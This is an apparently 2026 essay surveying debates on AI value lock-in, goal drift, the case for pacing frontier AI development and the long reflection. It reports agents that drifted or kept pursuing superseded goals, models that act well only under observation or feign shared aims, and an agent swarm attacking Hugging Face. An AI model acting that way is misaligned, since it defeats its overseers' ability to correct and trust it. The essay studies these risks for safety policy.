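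In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) separated two processes that he thought MacAskill had confused in an earlier book. In one, an immortal power takes over the world and freezes its values. In the other, nobody takes over, but competition gradually selects the values that are best at spreading. Hanson was sceptical of the first, because the only remotely adequate route he saw to it was for a single AI to leap far ahead of everyone else, which he thought unlikely. He also noted that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Cities, clubs and nations can outlive all their members and still change greatly, and software can last forever but "consistently rots". He added that even a world ruler would probably meet rival aliens in about a billion years.

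The point about aliens matters little to anyone deciding what to do now, since a tyranny lasting a billion years would be bad enough. *AGI and Lock-in* partly answers the point about immortality, because its argument relies on resets, testing and exact copies as well as long life. An AI regime could reset its AI to its original state, which a nation can't do with its founders. But software often stops working because the world around it changes, and a regime that froze its AI might fall behind a rival that kept improving its own. Hanson's objection is therefore much stronger in a world with several powers. Finnveden agreed that such a world could prevent lock-in, although he thought the powers might agree on a permanent compromise or settle into a stable balance if defence were strong enough.

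Hanson's distinction also affects how much it matters, in the competition frame, who leads. The leader's values matter enormously if one power can make its values permanent, but much less in the long run if competition will eventually select the same values whoever is ahead today. Even in that case, the leader's values could still matter a great deal to everyone alive now.

### Whether AI would keep its goals

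Experiments so far have given mixed results on whether AI agents stick to their goals. *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of goal drift, found that every agent it tested drifted more in long tasks that required adapting under pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. Each model was told to maximise profit while managing a simulated investment fund, but also received messages urging it to favour companies with low emissions. The newer models followed their instructions almost perfectly for 30 steps.

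The researchers then had the newer models take over from an older one that had already drifted. Several adopted its mistakes, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.1 consistently avoided them across the tests. In another experiment, the researchers changed the instructions partway through, and the standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. A regime might find this persistence useful, but it would be dangerous if the original goal was a mistake.

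These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the tests were short. The drift also came from what the models had read, so a fresh copy wouldn't have it. That supports frequent resets, but an AI that had to read its predecessors' records to do its job could still inherit their errors.

A regime that kept improving its AI would face the harder problem of preserving the AI's goals through each upgrade. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that formal proofs of goal preservation apply to idealised agents, and that one experiment found alignment-related behaviour can shift over a limited series of updates. Nobody yet knows what happens over a longer series. A regime could avoid this danger by never upgrading its AI, but only if it had no rivals to fear.

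AI could also keep values from changing without anyone planning it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models societies whose norms change while people use AI frequently. It finds a risk of value lock-in when the AI's alignment doesn't adapt as norms change. Because this is a mathematical model, it can't show how strong the effect would be in a real society. But it suggests that well-meaning companies could make values harder to change by aligning AI too rigidly with what people want today.

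### Lock-in that people might want

Some permanent arrangements could be good. Karnofsky gave the example of protections for human rights, and many people would like to ensure that nobody ever uses a weapon capable of ending civilisation. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could resist all sources of change except those that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. A society might need to make some arrangements permanent to stop a future tyrant from locking in something worse. MacAskill called this the "lock-in paradox" in the book Hanson reviewed.

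Hanson feared that a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations, or to protect a long period of reflection, would also be strong enough to make its own values permanent. This is a serious problem for the caution frame, because its best outcome requires somebody to stop others from taking irreversible steps. Many separate governments enforcing the same treaty would be safer than a single central power, but they would find it harder to stop anyone who cheated.

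A measure that prevents disaster can also make the future permanently worse. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a hypothetical world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioweapons this century from 1% to zero, but permanently make the future 5% less valuable by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. If survival without the government is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. The government would be worth having only if the risk it removed were greater than 5%.

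The same paper distinguishes between postponing lock-in and improving what people lock in. Treaties on space or digital beings could expire unless governments renewed them, and a temporary ban could stop anyone from claiming other star systems. If something has to become permanent soon, power could at least be widely distributed when it does. MacAskill told Wiblin in February 2026 that making today's best guesses permanent risks locking in errors nobody can yet see. That risk is a good reason to start with arrangements that expire.

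### A reason for caution and for competition

Because lock-in is possible, people in the caution frame want to put off any step that nobody can undo, since a later generation can still take it. People in the competition frame want to hurry for the same reason, because a tyrant may act first. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists both preventing autocracy and slowing the intelligence explosion as ways to keep options open.

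The two can conflict. For example, a coalition of democracies could adopt a permanent constitution today that is worth 80 out of 100, or debate for ten years and adopt one worth 90. But during each year of debate, there is some chance that a tyrant will impose a permanent regime worth 20. Waiting is worth about 83 if that chance is 1% a year and about 77 if it is 2%, so the coalition should wait if the yearly risk is below about 1.5%.

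The coalition could also use its strength to keep that risk low while it waited, as some people in the competition frame hope a patient winner would. MacAskill's escape velocity is a reason to doubt that the coalition would ever give up that power, because each extension could look like a sensible precaution.

### What evidence would settle the question

No experiment can last a million years, but researchers could test the early steps of lock-in. They could give an AI a complicated set of values, have it train and check its successor, and repeat this for hundreds of generations. They should also plant hidden flaws in some generations to see whether supervisors that share the same design notice them. If values kept drifting despite resets and outside checks, the case for lock-in would be much weaker.

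Progress in reading an AI's internal reasoning would show whether a ruler could verify that its systems were loyal, and whether two countries could trust an AI to enforce a treaty between them. It matters just as much whether rivals can keep up with the leader. If they keep catching up within months even as AI does more of the research, a single dominant regime is less likely. If the leader pulls steadily further ahead, Hanson's main objection is much weaker.

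Failures in these tests would be less conclusive than successes, because a regime could start with AI that was just stable enough to keep it in power while its researchers worked on the remaining flaws.

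## How much delay does safety need, and how much can be had?

If AI could make a mistake permanent, a few years' delay to avoid one seems a small sacrifice. But delay helps only if researchers can use the time to make AI safer and somebody can bring it about. People who agree that AI is advancing too fast disagree widely on both points. Some think an extra year or two would do a great deal of good, and others want more than a decade. The steps Anthropic announced in November 2026 would probably gain a few weeks.

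### How hard alignment is

Karnofsky's first open question on Cold Takes was how difficult alignment will be, because the answer strongly affects which frame to favour. He raised it again in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022), as one of the questions where even well-argued guesses could help people spend much more money productively. He thought most of these questions were vague, open-ended and extremely hard to investigate.

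The survey he cited in 2021, with answers from below 5% to above 95%, was *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bensinger asked how much existential risk came from humanity doing too little technical safety research, and how much from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%. Only 44 of the roughly 117 people he asked replied, and he warned that people's views may have affected whether they did.

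The value of delay depends on how fast research reduces the risk. Bensinger asked about the size of the risk, so even a precise answer to his questions would leave the need for delay unknown. Two people might both put the risk at 60% and disagree about delay. Someone who thinks each year of research removes ten percentage points would value a year's delay highly. Someone who thinks nobody has a useful idea of what to work on would see little point in it, unless the time is good for something other than alignment research.

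### Why faster research still needs time

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the fullest recent account of how delay fits in with everything else that safety requires. He works at Anthropic but was writing for himself. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), he distinguished three abilities:

- safety progress, the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely;
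- risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given development involves;
- capability restraint, the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

Developers need risk evaluation, restraint and safety progress at each new level of capability. They use risk evaluation to find out whether their safety methods are good enough for the next step. If the methods fall short, restraint gives researchers time to improve them, and development can continue once they are good enough. A company that is bad at one of the three has to be better at the others. If its tests are poor, for example, it has to stop well short of the danger, because it can't tell where the danger begins.

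Carlsmith therefore wanted standards that apply again at every stage, rather than a single long pause that solves the problem for good. He wanted developers to have a realistic way to meet those standards and get permission to continue. He also wanted people to build the brakes early, so that they could slow down if stronger evidence of danger appeared.

Carlsmith complained that opponents of restraint often avoid its basic logic. Some admit that in some realistic scenarios, humanity survives only by holding AI back. If they still reject restraint, he wrote, their position for those scenarios amounts to "our plan is to die". The challenge is fair, but it doesn't show that any particular attempt at restraint is wise. He accepted that a bad attempt could concentrate power or hand an advantage to authoritarian governments.

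Many people in AI companies hope that AI will soon do the alignment research itself. Carlsmith thought this would help a lot, because human researchers are scarce and slow, but that it would still matter how much time the AI had. Suppose alignment needs ten years of work at human speed, and companies will reach the dangerous level of capability in five. If AI makes alignment research 20 times faster, the work takes six months. But if AI speeds up capability research just as much, companies reach the dangerous level in three months, which is still half the time alignment needs.

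However, the shortfall has shrunk from five years to three months, so a fairly short delay could close it. Automation might greatly shorten the calendar delay that safety needs without eliminating it. It would also make a month of delay late in the process worth far more than one in 2023.

This works only if AI is about as good at alignment research as it is at making AI more capable. Some evidence is encouraging. The blog Noahpinion described a project in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers each had five to seven days to work on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% and the people by 23%. But this was one problem, and the researchers could measure success on it. Nobody can yet measure whether a system more capable than its makers is only pretending to share their aims, and an AI that does the research might itself be misaligned.

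### A year or two, or many years

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland wants many years to make it very small. Lifland had already taken into account the AI companies' plans, which he called "nebulous", to speed up safety research with AI.

Part of this disagreement may come from different standards. If the risk is 20% today and halves with every year of research, two more years would bring it to 5%, which most people would call a great reduction, but getting it to 0.1% would take nearly eight years. Under these assumptions, Amodei's claim about a year or two and Lifland's claim about many years would both be true. But they also disagree about the facts. In November Amodei wrote that "with the right choices" people could make the risks very small, and he didn't suggest that this would take close to eight years.

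Carlsmith's view is somewhere in between. He guessed that a wise and well-coordinated civilisation would hold back superintelligence for at least several years. He expected the early years of delay to be the most valuable, because researchers would start with the easiest improvements.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a much longer delay. They think today's humans are not clever enough to solve alignment and should first find ways to make people more intelligent. Carlsmith expected biological methods to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop them, create the enhanced people and wait for those people to do the research at the speed of a human brain. Simulating whole brains on computers could remove that speed limit, but he thought the technology was far away without a lot of help from AI, and he cited an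 estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it.

### What anyone would do with the time

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter to AI laboratories. It asked them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but they carried on.

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the question about such proposals was always "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception, cheating or hacking. By 2026 models could do these things, and Amodei's answer to the question had changed.

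This is a good reason to expect more from alignment research now than in 2023. But the signatories also wanted laboratories to spend the pause agreeing on shared safety protocols that independent experts would audit, and that work didn't depend on better models. More than three years later, Amodei was himself proposing common standards and outside evaluators, and Anthropic was only beginning to work with evaluators inside the company. Starting this work earlier could have been useful even if alignment researchers had learned nothing.

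People have cited the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents as evidence for both estimates of how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks it shows why extra time is useful now. The agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, a behavior nobody could have studied in a 2023 chatbot. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

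Someone who expects alignment to take many years can point to the same events. If a leading company couldn't control agents that were far from superintelligent, it is hard to be confident that two more years will be enough to learn to control systems that can outwit their makers. The incident is good evidence that current methods are inadequate, but researchers can learn little from it about how fast those methods are improving. They would also need to know whether later, more capable models fail this way less often.

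### Ways to slow down

Companies or governments could slow AI development at several points. (Who would enforce the rules is a separate problem.)

Amodei proposed a waiting period before a new model may help build its successors. It would initially last 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could make it much longer. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without any human intervention or understanding.

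*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives a more detailed version, which includes a way to check when the wait began. The company sends an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights. Until the wait ends, the company may use that version only for safety tests and further training. The wait could start at ten days and rise to 90, because some faults take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many agents work together or during long tasks.

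*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a stricter rule, under which companies could use only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or align its successor to itself.

Another measure is a cap on the share of a company's computing that goes into making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a version in which the company logs every job its chips run, sorts the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, and publishes the totals, which an independent auditor verifies. In its example, a company uses 64% of its computing for capability research, 19% for customers and 4% for other research. The cap would move most of the 64% to customers and to work such as safety research.

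Sorting the jobs is difficult because a lot of safety research also makes models more useful. Larsen and Dean would count towards the cap any job that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This closes a loophole but could discourage some valuable safety work. Lifland and colleagues suggested requiring a company to use at least 70% of its computing for customers and 25% for safety research, and to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. The company would then have little to gain from disguising capability research as safety research, because its rivals could read it.

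Capability thresholds depend on evidence instead of a fixed period or share. Once a model reaches a certain level, the company has to show that safety and security have kept up before it goes further. It makes a safety case, an argument that the model will not cause harm or escape human control, and stops if outside auditors find the argument unconvincing. In principle this is better than the other measures, because it delays only what is dangerous and lasts as long as the danger does. Lifland and colleagues thought a well-run version would be ideal. They gave less than 1% existential risk per month as an example of a limit, which is still high, since a 1% monthly risk would add up to about 45% over five years.

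*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues against relying on such thresholds yet. It argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to fall back on their own judgement under heavy pressure to approve, and companies might continue much as before with the auditors' approval. Westover compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. In Carlsmith's terms, thresholds depend on good risk evaluation, while waiting periods and caps work without it but delay safe and dangerous work alike.

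A company can also postpone a training run or deploy a finished model in stages, first to testers, then to selected partners and then to everyone. Staged deployment gives other people time to prepare, as it did for the makers of Firefox. But it may do little to slow development, because companies that learn from training can find out how to build more powerful models without deploying the ones they have, according to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*.

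### How much time these measures would gain

The AI Futures Project has estimated some of these delays with its model of how AI speeds up AI research. Lifland reported the estimates for training delays and waiting periods, and Larsen and Dean reported the estimate for a computing cap.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One large training run starts six weeks late | dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
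| 14-day waiting period | full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 day waiting period | full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 60 to 90 day waiting period | automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on computing for capability research | the intelligence explosion | about a year |

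Postponing a training run gains little time because the company's researchers keep testing ideas, and the run can use better methods when it starts. Lifland thought the estimate of 2 to 3 days was slightly too low.

A waiting period has a similar weakness. Gould and Bostock (2026) explained in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the company keeps using its previous model during the wait, and that model is only slightly worse. If the previous model makes research twice as fast as people could manage alone, and the new one makes it three times as fast, then during a 60-day wait the company does 120 days' worth of ordinary research instead of 180. With the new model, it makes up the missing 60 days' worth in 20 days, so the wait delays it by 20 days. If the new model made research ten times as fast, the same wait would delay it by 48 days. Waiting periods therefore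 cause the most delay when each model is a big improvement on the last, which is also when they are most needed.

Because delays add up over several generations of AI models, Gould and Bostock got a total delay of 126 days from a 60-day wait and 37 days from a 14-day wait. They used the AI Futures Project's model too, so their results show that the calculation can be repeated but don't confirm that the model is right.

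The estimates for the 60 to 90 day wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Lifland called this generous. Amodei would apply the wait only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might use many small improvements without triggering it. The estimates are also medians of wide distributions, and they depend on how much AI speeds up research now and how much more it will do so later. Google DeepMind and METR have published quite different findings on the current speedup.

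Anthropic has promised to try the 14-day version. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this almost too inadequate for words. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he thought he should have said 85 instead of 50. If there are six more generations of Claude, as he assumed, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks. Lifland was less critical, calling the delay "non-negligible".

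The cap gains more delay because it slows research directly, but its effect wears off if the company keeps buying chips. Cutting capability research from 64% to 15% of the company's computing leaves it with less than a quarter of the computing it had. If the company's total computing triples every year, capability research will be back to its earlier level of computing in about 16 months. Larsen and Dean thought a year was probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and wanted governments to use it to set up something more durable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean favoured combining a cap, which slows research immediately, with a long waiting period, whose benefits would come later.

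Governments could also slow the growth of computing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In this model, halving the growth rate of computing also halves the growth rate of task length. An improvement that would have taken three years would take six, a much longer delay than any in the table. But the model excludes the scenario that most worries people who want to slow down, in which AI keeps speeding up its own development through better software alone.

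### Whether a pause would undo itself

The overhang that Karnofsky mentioned as a drawback of delay can also be an objection to slowing down at all. If enough chips and ideas piled up while companies held back, then as soon as the restriction ended, AI might jump to where it would have been without it.

According to AI Impacts, such a jump would happen only if companies could catch up quickly and the restriction ended suddenly or was easy to evade. There would be no sudden jump if the restriction lasted or if governments lifted it gradually.

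It is unclear how well companies could catch up after a pause. Suppose AI is due to reach a dangerous level in month 36, and companies stop doing bigger training runs from month 12 to month 30. If progress then resumes at its old rate, AI reaches that level in month 54, 18 months late. If companies catch up at once, AI still reaches it in month 36, and the pause has done harm because researchers have only six months to study steadily stronger models instead of two years.

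AI Impacts expected companies to catch up only partly after a pause, for several reasons. Companies learn from each training run how to do a larger one. Better models also bring in revenue, investment and talented staff, and they help with research, so a company that stops making them loses some of what it would need to catch up.

The danger of a sudden jump when a delay ends depends on the measure. A waiting period allows training to continue, and the proposal posted under the username annawang avoided delaying training partly because better algorithms would build up during the delay. A cap on computing is riskier, because if it ended overnight, the company in Larsen and Dean's example could more than quadruple the computing it uses for capability research the next day. Lifland's plan to pause first and then negotiate has the same problem if the talks fail, though he would resume as slowly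 as possible.

Ending a slowdown gradually would help with overhang. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) recommends caps that rise over time or taxes with a variable rate, because nobody can know in advance when the critical period will come. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thought that halting AI and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder, but that choosing the speed of development was different. Overhang is therefore a strong objection to a total pause with a fixed end date, but a much weaker one to adjustable limits.

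### Whether the available delay is enough

Amodei thinks safety needs an extra year or two, but his main proposal would not provide that much time. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day wait would gain about four months. Adding a 15% cap might bring the total above a year, although delays from different measures don't necessarily add up. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States' lead over China in AI computing, about ninefold, is large enough to allow such measures.

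If safety needs several years, other powers would have to slow down too. Carlsmith guessed that a large coalition of countries could control computing well enough to stop anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years. Advanced chips come from a few companies, and developers mostly use them in big data centres that are hard to hide. Research on algorithms is much easier to hide, and it limits how long chip controls can work.

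Carlsmith cited an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leader paused, a secret project with a tenth of its computing could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The estimate ranges from 5 to 14 months, so the project with a hundredth of the computing might need anything from under three years to nearly eight. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause, since fewer people and chips would be devoted to improving them, but using AI to do the research could speed up progress. Carlsmith thought these difficulties might make a pause lasting decades unworkable, which is a problem for anyone who believes that humans must first become more intelligent.

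More resources could make up for some of the missing time. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving some from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduced the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the initial risk was lower. This delayed no new capability. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

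This result depends on the assumption that more computing power produces more useful knowledge about safety. If researchers lack good ideas rather than chips, more computing power will help them much less. Even if Gan is right, a 51% chance of catastrophe would still be a very strong reason to seek more time as well.

### What would settle the disagreement

The best evidence of how much delay safety needs would be a record of how fast safety is improving. Companies could run the same tests on each new model and publish how often it deceives users or attacks outside systems. Amodei's estimate would look much more plausible if failures became steadily rarer as models became more capable, and Lifland's would if each generation failed in serious ways that nobody had predicted. Models that recognise tests could make this record misleading by behaving well only when they expect to be watched. Researchers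 would therefore also need to predict correctly, from a model's internal workings, how it will behave outside the tests.

It should be easier to find out how much delay the measures provide. Anthropic could use its 14-day experiment to compare the speed of its research before and after it starts using each new model, since the value of a waiting period depends heavily on that difference. Audited computing records would show whether companies with less computing for capability research advance more slowly. The postponed training run could also provide a little evidence about overhang. If the resulting model is as good as the earlier trend predicted for a run that started on time, the six weeks gained almost nothing.

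## Would more time for reflection and worldwide progress lead to a better outcome?

If researchers solved alignment tomorrow, AI would do what its owners wanted, but they might want the wrong things, so people in the caution frame would still have a reason to wait. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky hoped that whoever led in AI would put off permanent decisions and leave time for progress around the world, which would make a good outcome for everyone more likely. This assumes that people in a later, richer and better-informed world would choose better than people today.

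### Ord's three stages

The best-known plan for using the time is the long reflection, which Toby Ord described in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Humanity would first reach what Ord calls existential security, where the risk of destroying its own future is low and stays low. People would then take their time to work out what they want, and only afterward try to achieve it, perhaps across many galaxies. Ord compared the first two stages to designing a constitution for humanity. Robin Hanson quoted and attacked that passage in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (Overcoming Bias, 2021).

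Ord thought the reflection might take centuries or more. William MacAskill, who promoted the idea with him, once suggested a million years. In another early interview, quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. He compared this to someone thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is proportional to about seven hours of an 80-year life, which still seems a short time to spend choosing a career.

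During a period of reflection, only irreversible decisions would have to wait, such as settling other star systems, designing new kinds of minds or adopting a constitution that AI enforces forever. Doctors could still cure diseases, economies could grow and voters could replace their governments. Ord compared the period to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects lasted for centuries while ordinary life carried on. The line between irreversible steps and ordinary progress isn't always clear, though. Ord's examples of irreversible steps included genetically improving human biology, which might begin as medicine.

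He was also less keen on slowing technology than many people in the caution frame. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast about *The Precipice*, he advised against trying to slow it, because other countries might get ahead, and said people should focus on making humanity wiser.

### Why a later world might choose better

People have often been confident in moral views that their descendants found appalling. Aristotle thought deeply about ethics and still defended slavery. *For A Deep Reflection* (2026) points out that if people had settled the galaxy a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them. Sixty years ago they would have taken segregation, and today they might take factory farming. It would be surprising if the present generation were the first to make no serious moral mistakes.

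That is a good reason to think today's values contain errors, but a weaker reason to think that waiting would correct them. One way values could improve is for more people to gain a say. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, attributes much of the progress against discrimination and cruelty to arguments, protests and strikes by the victims. If people in poor or repressive countries became richer and freer, more of them could object to a permanent decision before anyone made it.

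Wealth may also change what people want. In the World Values Survey, which covers people's beliefs in many countries, people care less about survival and more about expressing themselves as their societies industrialise and then move to knowledge-based work. There is only weak evidence that very rich people become more generous as they run out of things to buy for themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that amount.

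Finally, more equal countries can make fairer deals. The terms of a deal depend on what each side could do without one. Today a country with no rockets and no advanced AI has little to withhold in negotiations over space, so it might have to accept whatever it is offered. After a generation of growth, it could negotiate better terms.

### How small the target may be

The value of waiting also depends on how good the future would be if nobody thought much about it. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that many futures that would delight people fall far short of what is possible. They compare futures with a "best feasible future", which is better than 99.99% of the ways things could go. On this scale, extinction has zero value, a "mostly-great" future has at least half the value of the best feasible one, and a "eutopia" has at least 90%.

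They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are free, happy and at peace, on an Earth where nature has recovered. Even this world could contain a huge mistake that nobody noticed. Its population might be tiny compared with what the galaxy could support, which matters if extra happy lives make the world better. People might own digital minds that ought to be free, even if those minds were content. But if every digital mind had a vote, the minds could multiply until humans had almost no influence, which some people would see as the loss of nearly everything worthwhile.

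To show how one mistake could do so much damage, the essay offers a toy model in which the value of the future is several scores between 0 and 1 multiplied together. The scores might measure, for example, how well people treat digital minds or how they share out space. With five factors, the results look like this:

| Scores on the five factors | Average score | Value of the future |
| --- | --- | --- |
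| 0.8 on all five | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 on all five | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 1 on four, 0.1 on the other | 0.82 | 0.10 |

The future in the bottom row has a slightly higher average than the one in the top row but less than a third of its value. If the real world is like this, waiting could be very useful, because modest improvements in many decisions multiply. Making even one of those decisions permanent too early could also ruin the rest. But this assumes that the effects of the decisions multiply. A society that got one thing wrong might make up for it elsewhere, in which case haste would do much less harm.

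The scale is also open to dispute. Common-sense utopia scores below one half only if a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than that utopia. Many people would refuse the coin toss, and they have less reason to want a long reflection, because a future they consider good enough may be fairly close. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious, but they think very few plausible moral theories can justify such a relaxed view.

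### Whether people would agree in the end

A long debate helps only if it leads people to better values, or at least to a workable compromise, and they then act on the result. *Convergence and Compromise* argues that most people are unlikely to converge. They agree today that health and wealth are valuable largely because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, somebody who thinks only pleasure matters will want a very different world from somebody who values knowledge and friendship. The essay compares this to two people who set off from the same spot and can be far apart only after they have travelled a long way.

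AI advisers might not bring people's views back into agreement. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and everyone else could choose AI advisers the same way. Many people also wouldn't care what they would believe after a million years of thought, and would rather rely on their current views.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think this problem remains whether or not there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. If there are, they may seem so alien that people refuse to act on them. If there aren't, people who start with different values have no particular reason to end up with the same ones.

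Past progress is only weak evidence against this pessimism. Liberal values may have spread because liberal countries won wars and grew rich, and that advantage could disappear once AI does all the work. Progress has also been uneven. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. Farmed animals can't organise to demand better treatment, and neither could digital minds trained never to complain.

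Compromise looks more promising than agreement. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority wants as much happiness as possible across the universe. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. This works only if the minority has enough power to bargain and nobody can extort concessions by threatening to create things others find horrible.

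Waiting could make such a bargain harder. Someone today might happily accept only a tiny share of the universe in exchange for a comfortable life. Once they have every comfort, they may care mainly about owning more galaxies, which leaves much less to trade. So it may be better to agree on some broad terms early and leave the details for later.

### Viatopia

MacAskill has since proposed "viatopia" as a more general aim than the long reflection (MacAskill 2026, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*). A viatopia is a society that is on track for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. A teenager who doesn't know what to do in life can still see that a good education will help. In the same way, a society could try to become rich, avoid war and catastrophe, keep its options open and set up its debates so that better arguments tend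 to win.

This could take the form of a long reflection, but MacAskill no longer thinks it has to last long, since it might take only a short time if AI does enough of the thinking. That would avoid much of the difficulty of keeping the world unchanged for centuries. It would also mean relying heavily on AI's moral reasoning, and MacAskill had earlier called it reckless to tell AI to work out what is right and then do it. He wanted AI to supply arguments and people to make the judgements, at least at first. If people have to understand those arguments and be persuaded by them, human speed will still limit the process.

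MacAskill defines viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of the best feasible future. In *Convergence and Compromise*, he put the expected value of the future at 5–10% of what it could be, assuming humanity survives. That figure would have to rise at least fivefold for today's world to qualify as viatopia. These numbers are personal judgements, but they explain why he thinks improving the future could matter as much as surviving.

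A reader, David Mathers, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia would be better at describing viatopia. MacAskill's list is a partial answer, because it is easier to see that war is bad than to say what the perfect society is. The answer is weaker for the items about reflection. Another reader, Wei Dai, pointed out that people strongly disagree about which arguments are better, so a society can't simply arrange for the better ones to win.

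### A wait that nobody can end

Hanson thought that only a world government could enforce a long reflection, and he feared that a power that strong could make its own values permanent. Large changes often come from many small, uncoordinated choices. For example, a city can come to depend on cars without anyone deciding that it should, and changing it back is then enormously expensive. A government would have to interfere far more to prevent all such changes for centuries than to prevent a nuclear war. People would also get used to a static world and start to think it was ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

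*Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* replies that Hanson dislikes the idea of a long reflection because he doesn't much want the future to be good by present human values. That may explain why he sees so little benefit in waiting, but it doesn't answer the point about the veto, which should worry anyone.

A better reply is that Ord doesn't want to stop all change. He prefers the bare minimum of binding international rules, and he rejects a single world state because it could itself make bad values permanent. In a comment on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), he described the long reflection as a continuation of the messy process that has improved morality over thousands of years through politics, religion, philosophy and civil society. This version is much less frightening than the one Hanson attacked, but it also offers less protection, because small choices could still add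 up to something irreversible during the reflection.

The order of the stages is also a problem. According to an Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Long reflection*, reaching safety may itself require irreversible decisions of the kind that people were supposed to reflect on first, such as creating a powerful world authority to prevent catastrophes. Wei Dai thinks humanity can't be secure until it has fixed its own flaws, since overconfident people might cut the reflection short or let it go badly wrong.

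### Worse values, and the people who gain from delay

More time could also make values worse. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that restricting physical progress could weaken people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. People who only debate have few chances to discover their mistakes, and ideas that spread well can win whether or not they are true. This objection is serious for a society devoted to philosophy but much weaker against a ban on a few irreversible steps, because people could still try new ways of living on Earth.

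Wei Dai has doubts even about that. He thinks people are bad at philosophy, don't realise how bad they are, and often use morality to compete for status. They are also easy to manipulate with flattery or plausible arguments, and AI could produce a lot of both. He still wants to wait, because humans have made progress on these flaws over very long periods. Ord was sympathetic and saw Dai's idea as part of his own. Neither can say exactly what produced the earlier progress, so they can't be sure it would continue in a world full of persuasive AI.

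Any delay also keeps today's powerful people in charge for longer, and they may use the time to protect their position. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), another essay by MacAskill, gives an example. Researchers have known for decades about better voting methods than having each person pick one candidate and electing whoever gets the most votes, yet almost no major institution has adopted them, because changing the rules changes who has power. Owners of AI systems might resist giving those systems rights for the same reason. But going ahead immediately would usually favour the powerful even more, since they have the rockets and the computers. Delay at least gives others a chance to catch up, provided the rules don't stop them.

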